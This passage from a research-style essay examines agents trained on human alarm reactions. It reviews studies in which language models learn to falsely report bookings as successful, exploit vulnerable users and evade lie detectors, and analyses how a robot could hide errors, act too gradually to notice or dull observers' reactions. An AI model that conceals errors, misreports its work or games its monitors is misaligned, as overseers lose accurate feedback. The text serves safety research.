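Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a general theory of such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every action with one fixed reward function, but in their theory the reward for an action also depends on θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ. In the example with the plates, θ is the owner's sensitivity.

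If the system records the person's reaction at each moment, the agent maximizes

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

in which each step is scored by the person as they are at that step. A live channel works in this way. Carroll and colleagues call the sum real-time reward and illustrate its weakness with a recommender system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects at first, so the first conspiracy video scores −100. He then likes such videos, and each later one scores 100. Over two steps the system breaks even, and from the third step on it does better by converting him.

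They say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how θ develops, compared with doing nothing. This comparison does not quite separate drift from induced habituation. A robot that does nothing makes no noise, so an owner who gets used to a careful robot at work would count as influenced. For alarm, a better comparison would be with a robot that does the same job without unnecessary slips.

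One of their theorems concerns a person with two possible states who can change permanently from the first to the second. If the agent can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the change. Suppose even a careful robot loses 0.05 points per step to unavoidable alarms from an alert owner, but only 0.02 from a dulled one. If the robot loses 6.5 points in dulling the owner, it recovers them after about 217 steps. The theorem does not apply directly to habituation, which wears off, and a real robot would also lose points on the occasional slips needed to keep the owner dull.

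A short horizon can rule out influence that takes many steps, and it can end before influence makes up for the reward lost at the start. Both effects protect the owner in the example. But a short horizon can also encourage influence, because the agent ignores any reward it loses later. Clickbait, for example, gets a recommender system an immediate click but erodes the user's trust. A system that looks only one step ahead keeps choosing clickbait, while one with a longer horizon learns to avoid it.

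Clickbait also shows that a one-step learner can change people if the action that changes them is rewarded immediately. Suppose a robot gains 1.5 points for the time saved by a hasty movement and loses 1 point for alarming its owner. It will keep making the movement, and the owner will get used to it as a side effect. Unlike a user who tires of clickbait, an owner who reacts less never lowers the robot's reward later. Extending the horizon would therefore reveal no later loss of reward unless the reward also counted the damage to the owner's responsiveness.

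Designers can also reintroduce a long horizon by accident. Suppose they train twenty robots as one-step learners for a month and keep the one that caused the fewest alarms. If one robot happened to dull its owner's reactions early on, the designers may select it, even though each of the twenty optimized only its next reward.

Scoring everything by the person's initial state would remove the direct reward for dulling their reactions, but Carroll and colleagues show that this has drawbacks, including ignoring good reasons to change. An owner who was terrified of a harmless robot on the first day and is now comfortable with it would still count as terrified. Getting used to harmless movements is a benefit, and it may even make the remaining alarm more informative. It becomes a problem when the owner also gets used to errors.

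### Hidden states behind the feedback

The theory of partial observability described earlier treats the observer as stateless, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, drop that assumption. Their example is a reader who becomes happy, frustrated or amused while a language model writes, and whose satisfaction depends on that mood as well as on the text. At each step the process is

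history → internal state u → satisfaction r(s, u, a) → feedback

where s is the visible state and a is the agent's action. The history includes everything that has happened and every earlier internal state. The agent sees the feedback but never u or r.

The agent does not need to see the hidden states. Kausik and colleagues prove that it can instead use the probability of each state given the visible history, without changing any policy's expected total satisfaction. In the plates example, the robot does not need to measure the owner's sensitivity, because the number of slips so far determines it.

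Much of their work concerns how fast an agent can learn in such a setting. One simple approach treats every history as a separate situation, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Over ten steps in which the robot either slips or doesn't, there are 1,024 histories but only 11 possible levels of sensitivity. Their algorithms use this kind of structure to learn faster.

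Learning efficiently how past events shape a person's reactions helps if the aim is to satisfy the person, moods included. When the reaction is alarm, it has a drawback as well as a benefit. The owner's sensitivity affects the reward but not whether the robot breaks a glass. The agent will learn how to dull the owner's reactions just as efficiently, unless its designers separate the owner's sensitivity from the value of what the robot did.

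### Language models trained on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would learn through training to find and exploit people's weaknesses. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users.

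In one task, the model tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly if it admitted the error. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.

Another task came closer to changing the observer. The user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the simulation gave users who tried it a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and users went ahead much more often. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but the result shows that training can reward an early message for its effect on a later rating, even in a two-turn conversation.

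In the best-known result, most users of a simulated therapist rated it well for sound advice, but a few rated it well for encouraging harmful behavior. Even when these few were only 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behavior, while it treated almost everyone else properly. They may have been easier to recognize than real people would be, because the researchers had another model write background details that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist.

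A robot with several observers could do something similar without making anyone less responsive. If one member of the household barely reacts to errors, the robot could earn more reward by doing its careless work while that person is watching. The average alarm across the household would fall, and the robot would seem careful in tests with the other members.

The experiment is old and used a small model, and its conversations were too short to include gradual habituation. The 2026 work by Chang, Gomez and colleagues on gaze and mouse movements came closer to involuntary feedback from real people, but nobody was reacting to their language models during training, so those models could not make anyone less responsive either.

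### From small slips to grave errors

Habituation to small slips may not extend to grave errors. An observer who has grown used to clattering plates may still react to a child's scream, since in the experiment by Barry and colleagues a change of tone was enough to bring the response back. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* quotes a standard list of findings, including that habituation is strongest for weak stimuli and may not occur at all for very intense ones. In the cursor experiment by Iwane and colleagues, the brain also responded more strongly to larger errors.

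How much this protects the owner depends on q, which is now the fraction of the habituation to slips that also applies to cracks. With the earlier figures, cracking a glass carries a penalty of at least 12(1 − q). If q is below two-thirds, the penalty stays above 4, so the robot will keep going around the glass however many plates it has clattered. The evidence on changed stimuli makes a q of two-thirds or more doubtful for errors that look and sound nothing like slips.

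Some grave errors are less distinctive, though. A robot that often puts a cup in the wrong cupboard gets its owner used to misplaced objects, so a bottle of bleach among the soft drinks looks like just another misplaced object. An agent could also make each error only slightly worse than the last, avoiding the sudden change that restores the observer's response.

Intensity is not a reliable safeguard either. The sounds that Holliger and colleagues used were 120 decibels, about as loud as a siren at close range, and most of the startle responses still disappeared within 40 repetitions. People can therefore get used to some very intense events without first getting used to milder ones. If the owner lost 10 percent of their sensitivity with each cracked glass, the total alarm would stay below 120 points however many glasses the robot cracked. The robot lost 4 points for each glass it went around,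 so with 29 or more glasses it would have done better by cracking every one. Most owners would have unplugged it long before it cracked that many, but they are less likely to do so if the damage is hard to see or the same machine works among a changing crowd of strangers.

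## Training designs and tests that separate fewer errors from less alarm

Designers decide whether the reactions come from a live person or a learned model, and how the system uses them. Both decisions affect how the agent can avoid alarm.

| Design | Concealment | Gradual action | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live channel | Possible, because people react only to what they perceive | Possible, because people may miss small or slow errors and decoders may miss late reactions | Possible, because people change during training |
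| Learned reaction model | Possible, because a fixed model keeps its blind spots | Possible if the people in its training data did not react to gradual errors | Impossible if the model is fixed and ignores history |
| Reaction as the only reward | Easiest, because an unseen error loses nothing | Easiest, because slowness loses nothing either | Easiest with a live person, because nothing else penalizes slips |
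| Reaction added to a task reward | Harder, because sensors can penalize some unseen errors | Harder, because the task reward can penalize damage and delay | Harder, because task penalties do not shrink as people get used to errors |
| Reaction used only to call for inspection | Possible unless some inspections are random | Possible for the same reason | Possible, because a less responsive person triggers fewer inspections |

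A learned model of human reactions avoids habituation only if its inputs exclude past events. The network that predicted drivers' pulses received only the current camera image, so the thousandth near miss counted as much as the first. A model that also received the number of earlier near misses could learn that people react less over time, and an agent trained on its predictions could exploit this even with nobody present.

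If a reaction only prompts an inspection, a false alarm doesn't penalize careful work, because the inspector finds nothing wrong. In the earlier cracked-glass example, suppose the owner's alarm only prompts someone to examine the glass, and the robot loses 12 points if it is cracked. With a 10 percent chance of alarm, hiding the crack scores −2.2, which is still better than the −4 for going around the glass. Because false alarms carry no penalty, designers can raise the penalty for a cracked glass above 30 points, which makes hiding the crack score worse than going around.

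They can also inspect at random. If they check a share ρ of the movements that caused no alarm, they find a hidden crack with probability

0.1 + 0.9ρ

With a 12-point penalty, hiding stops paying when this exceeds 25 percent, so they would have to check about one quiet movement in six.

### Showing people the consequences first

Designers can also let observers see the outcome before measuring their reaction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this idea with chatbots that advise shoppers. A chatbot that earns its reward from ratings given right after a conversation benefits from making products sound better than they are. The shopper's immediate and hindsight valuations are

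V_now = Σ b(s | z) U(s, z)

V_later = Σ P(s) U(s, z)

where s is the state of the world, such as what a television can really do, and z is the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. U is the value of what the shopper then goes on to do. The shopper's beliefs b depend on what the chatbot said. P comes from a model that predicts the outcome without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot cannot raise its score by distorting the prediction. It can still influence what the shopper buys, but this helps only if the purchase turns out well.

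Liang and colleagues trained small language models on the preferences of a larger model that played a shopper. In the hindsight version, the simulated shopper found out whether the product met its requirements before giving feedback. In a study, 200 people then rated the resulting chatbots before and after finding out whether their own purchases met their requirements.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
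|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, although one gave much worse advice. These were deliberate ratings, but a bodily reaction to the same conversation would have depended on the same mistaken beliefs.

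A robot could similarly open the cupboard and show its owner the glasses before the system records a reaction. This prevents the robot from hiding anything the owner can see once the cupboard is open. A sped-up recording would also expose gradual errors. *LH-Deception* (2025) cites evidence that people judge lies only slightly better than chance one turn at a time, but that many deceptive strategies become recognizable across a whole sequence. Using a recording causes delay, because the owner has to watch it and the system has to work out which movement caused the damage. A recording also does not restore the reactions of an owner who no longer minds cracked glasses.

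People can also miss an error even when they can see all the evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the provided checks did not catch. Participants could read all the code and run their own tests, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 defects. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

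A watch recorded the participants' heart activity and breathing. These measures did not reliably differ between correct and defective code, or between the defects that people fixed and those they missed. The researchers compared whole tasks, so they could have overlooked brief reactions. Still, a reward based on these measures would have done little to favor correct code.

### Planting known errors

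Designers can check whether observers have become less responsive by showing them errors of known timing and severity. Airports test baggage screeners this way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. At many airports, screeners who miss too many of these pictures must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

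For a robot, let h be the share of planted errors that cause an alarm, f the share of correct movements that do, and m the share of the robot's ordinary movements that do. If planted and real errors are equally noticeable, the robot's true error rate is

e = (m − f) / (h − f)

Suppose alarms fall from 20 to 12 percent of movements during training, while f, the rate at which people react to correct movements, stays at 5 percent. If people still react to 60 percent of planted errors, the robot's error rate has fallen from 27 to 13 percent. But if they now react to only 30 percent of them, the error rate is 28 percent, about the same as before, and alarms have fallen only because people react to fewer of the robot's errors.

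Planted errors have to resemble the agent's own. If they all happen in plain view, they don't measure how often people miss errors hidden behind the robot's arm. Fifty-one airport screeners judged that 34 percent of the planted images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for loose items in trays and 8 percent for bags. Observers who react to such oddities in planted errors would seem more sensitive to real errors than they are.

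The planted errors should also vary in size and include omissions. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 29 percent of planted 2-point errors and 55 percent of planted 4-point errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The seven errors that no reviewer caught were all deletions of information. A robot that fails to turn off the stove similarly gives its owner nothing to react to.

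How often to plant errors is harder to decide. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people find fewer targets, and raise fewer false alarms, when 2 percent of images contain a target than when half do. *XRIndex* attributes this to people reporting targets less readily, with no apparent change in their ability to recognize them. Frequent planted errors could therefore make observers seem more alert than they would be to rare real ones. Involuntary reactions may instead be stronger when errors are rare, since surprise strengthens the brain's error response. It is safest to make planted errors about as common as real ones.

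Each planted error also causes the observer some distress and may get them used to errors. Designers should leave reactions to planted errors out of the agent's reward, because the agent did not choose those movements. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used recordings from an experiment with planted errors. Software forced a competent robot to make a poor movement about half the time, so every movement had a known label.

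### Changing observers and asking questions

Replacing observers before they get used to a robot limits how much it can gain by dulling their reactions. The replacements must be people who haven't been around the robot, since everyone in a household may already be used to the same clattering plates. A new observer in the same chair will still miss errors hidden from that spot, so designers should also vary where observers sit. People in different places notice different things, so together they can catch more errors. Litvak's AI reviewers showed a similar gain: the best one found 71 of the planted errors, while all of them together found 93.

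The main drawback is that decoders often work poorly on new people. Kim and colleagues note that many EEG systems need calibration for each user. In *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell from webcam video of people's faces whether they were watching a failure. Its balanced accuracy on nine new people was 50.4 percent, when guessing would give 50. A network this weak would give a robot almost no useful feedback from a stranger, though teams that entered the challenge improved on its baselines.

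Asking people questions can reveal errors that they notice without visibly reacting. In *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025), two coders marked errors in 16 hours of conversation with robots and voice assistants. They found 414 cases in which the machine did not behave as it should have, and users did not react to all of them. The coders found only 224 attempts by users to correct the machine, some of them made when it was working as designed.

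"How carefully did you check?" may be a more useful question than "Are you sure?" In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants' confidence barely distinguished the defects they fixed from those they missed, but their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked did. Sixteen participants who fixed one hidden defect and missed another rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they succeeded. Answering either question takes effort, which implicit feedback was supposed to avoid, and neither question helps if the owner cannot look inside the cupboard.

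### Keeping the reaction out of training

Giving a reaction less weight in the reward reduces, but does not remove, the incentive to exploit it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to get "Love" reactions from users. When these reactions were weighted heavily, the chatbot sometimes said "bye" over and over, apparently because affectionate goodbyes had drawn them before. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent. At a moderate weight, the share still rose to 2.0 percent, but the chatbot did not say the word over and over.

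Training against a monitor can teach concealment. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that some language models learned to evade a lie detector, while others became honest. The alternative is to train the agent on measured errors and use people's reactions only to check the result. If people then show more alarm while measured errors stay low, the sensors may be missing something that people can see.

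For this to work, the reaction has to stay out of everything that shapes the policy, not just the reward. Santaniello and colleagues tried several ways of using recorded brain signals to train a simulated robot arm. Adding the signals to the reward made little difference, but adding them to the arm's estimates of the future return from each action helped much more. An arm trained this way could still learn to prefer movements that people fail to notice. Selecting the robot with the fewest alarms would have a similar effect.

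The price of keeping reactions out is slower learning and no guidance on anything the sensors cannot measure.

### A game between agent, monitor and verifier

If designers do use a monitor in training, they can let it learn as the agent does. Li and colleagues proposed a game of this kind in November 2026. An agent does a task and earns R_obs, a reward for what an evaluator sees. A monitor reads the full record of what the agent did, then either describes a deception or reports that there was none. A verifier, which does not learn, checks the monitor's claim and gives it a score V:

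- +c for correctly exposing a deception
- 0 for correctly reporting that there was none
- −c for missing a deception or making an unsupported accusation

The monitor tries to maximize V, while the agent tries to maximize

R_obs − λV

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the experiments, Li and colleagues replaced negative scores with zero in the agent's reward, so the agent gained nothing when the monitor was wrong.

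The game is in equilibrium when the monitor makes the highest-scoring claim about every possible record and the agent cannot do better by changing its policy. Suppose the verifier is perfect and at least one of the truly best policies, π*, is honest. Li and colleagues prove that the agent is then honest in every equilibrium if, for each dishonest policy π,

λ × (average highest V under π) > D(π) − D(π*)

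D is again the evaluation error, observed return minus true return. It was 8.8 points for hiding the cracked glass and zero for going around it, so a penalty above 8.8 satisfies the condition. A penalty above 1.8 would be enough in that example, because hiding the crack earned only 1.8 points more than going around the glass. The condition is stricter because it ignores the difference in true value.

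The verifier can make mistakes as long as its average score for any claim is off by less than c/2. A correct claim deserves a score at least c higher than an incorrect one, so its average score will still be higher even if the verifier underrates it and overrates the incorrect one. The penalty must also stay large enough after allowing for these errors.

Li and colleagues started with agents that had already learned to deceive and tested the method on three benchmarks. In role-playing conversations, the agents had mistakes or bad motives to hide from a user. In a search task, they could use a forbidden source of correct answers, and in a shopping task, forbidden shortcuts. The table shows the results for the largest agent, Qwen3-8B. "Honest success" means completing the task without the forbidden tools.

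| Training | Deceptive role-playing answers | Honest success in search | Honest success in shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives verdicts | 80.1% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Fixed monitor that writes critiques | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| Monitor that learns | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |

In role-playing, both fixed monitors did worse than no monitor. With the fixed monitor that gave verdicts, deception fell early in training, then rose sharply as the agent found excuses that the monitor accepted. A much smaller monitor that learned did about as well as the one in the last row. The verifier mattered more than the monitor's size. When Li and colleagues removed a simple check that the monitor's quotations appeared in the record, the verifier accepted half of the false claims, its error exceeded the c/2 limit, and honest success in the search task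 fell to zero.

All of this depends on access to the full record. These agents acted through text and software tools, so a log could capture everything that mattered. A robot's record would also have to include the force on its gripper and what its owner could see at each moment. If no sensor registered the crack behind the arm, the monitor would have no evidence to cite, and the verifier should reject its suspicion even if it was correct. Catching a robot that dulls its owner's reactions would require weeks of records, and the verifier would have to count needless slips as a kind of deception.

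### The missing experiment

Researchers could test directly whether agents trained on live reactions learn to avoid errors or only alarm. Suppose a robot arm clears plastic glasses from a table while a person watches. The arm earns a reward for each glass it clears and loses reward when a decoder detects alarm from the person's EEG or skin conductance. Eight groups would cover every combination of three conditions:

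- **View:** the person sees the whole table, or a screen hides part of it.
- **Speed:** the arm chooses its speed and the size of its movements, or both are fixed.
- **Exposure:** a new person watches each session, or the same person watches ten.

Impact sensors would count knocks, and an inspector who had not watched the session would check every glass afterwards. Neither measurement would affect the reward. Each session would end with ten planted errors to measure how strongly the person still reacted. The arm would need to keep learning across sessions and value distant rewards highly, or slips might never increase its total reward.

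Two comparisons are also necessary. Training some arms on the measured errors instead of people's reactions would show how many errors are avoidable and where they normally occur. Having some people watch a careful arm for ten sessions would show how much their reactions decline when the arm makes no avoidable errors.

| Hypothesis | Pattern that would support it | Pattern that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
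| The arm learns to make fewer errors | Errors fall in step with alarms in all eight groups | Alarms fall but errors do not |
| It learns to conceal errors | With the screen, errors move behind it and alarms fall more than errors | The share of errors behind the screen matches that of arms trained on measured errors |
| It learns to act too gradually for people to react | Free speed lowers alarms but not damage, and speeded-up recordings of its errors cause more alarm than equally fast correct movements | Damage falls as much as alarms, or the speeded-up errors cause no extra alarm |
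| People's reactions drift | Reactions to planted errors decline even with the careful arm | Reactions to planted errors stay the same over ten sessions |
| The arm learns to dull people's reactions | It makes more harmless slips when the same person keeps watching, and that person's reactions decline more than with the careful arm | It makes no more slips than arms with new observers |

More than one of these hypotheses could be true. An arm might break fewer glasses overall and still move the remaining breakages behind the screen.

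The planted errors should come at the end of a session because noticing an error can make people more careful. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11.

Small declines in responsiveness would be easy to miss. An 80 percent chance, the usual standard, of detecting a drop from 60 to 45 percent in the share of planted errors that draw a reaction requires about 170 planted errors per group. At ten per session, each group needs 17 people, and probably more because reactions from the same person tend to be alike.

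The arm also needs enough attempts to discover these strategies, and ten sessions of 600 movements give it only 6,000. Researchers should first run the same learning algorithm with a simulated observer who cannot see behind the screen and reacts less after each slip. If the arm does not learn to exploit even that observer in 6,000 movements, researchers could learn little about the incentive from its failure to exploit real people.
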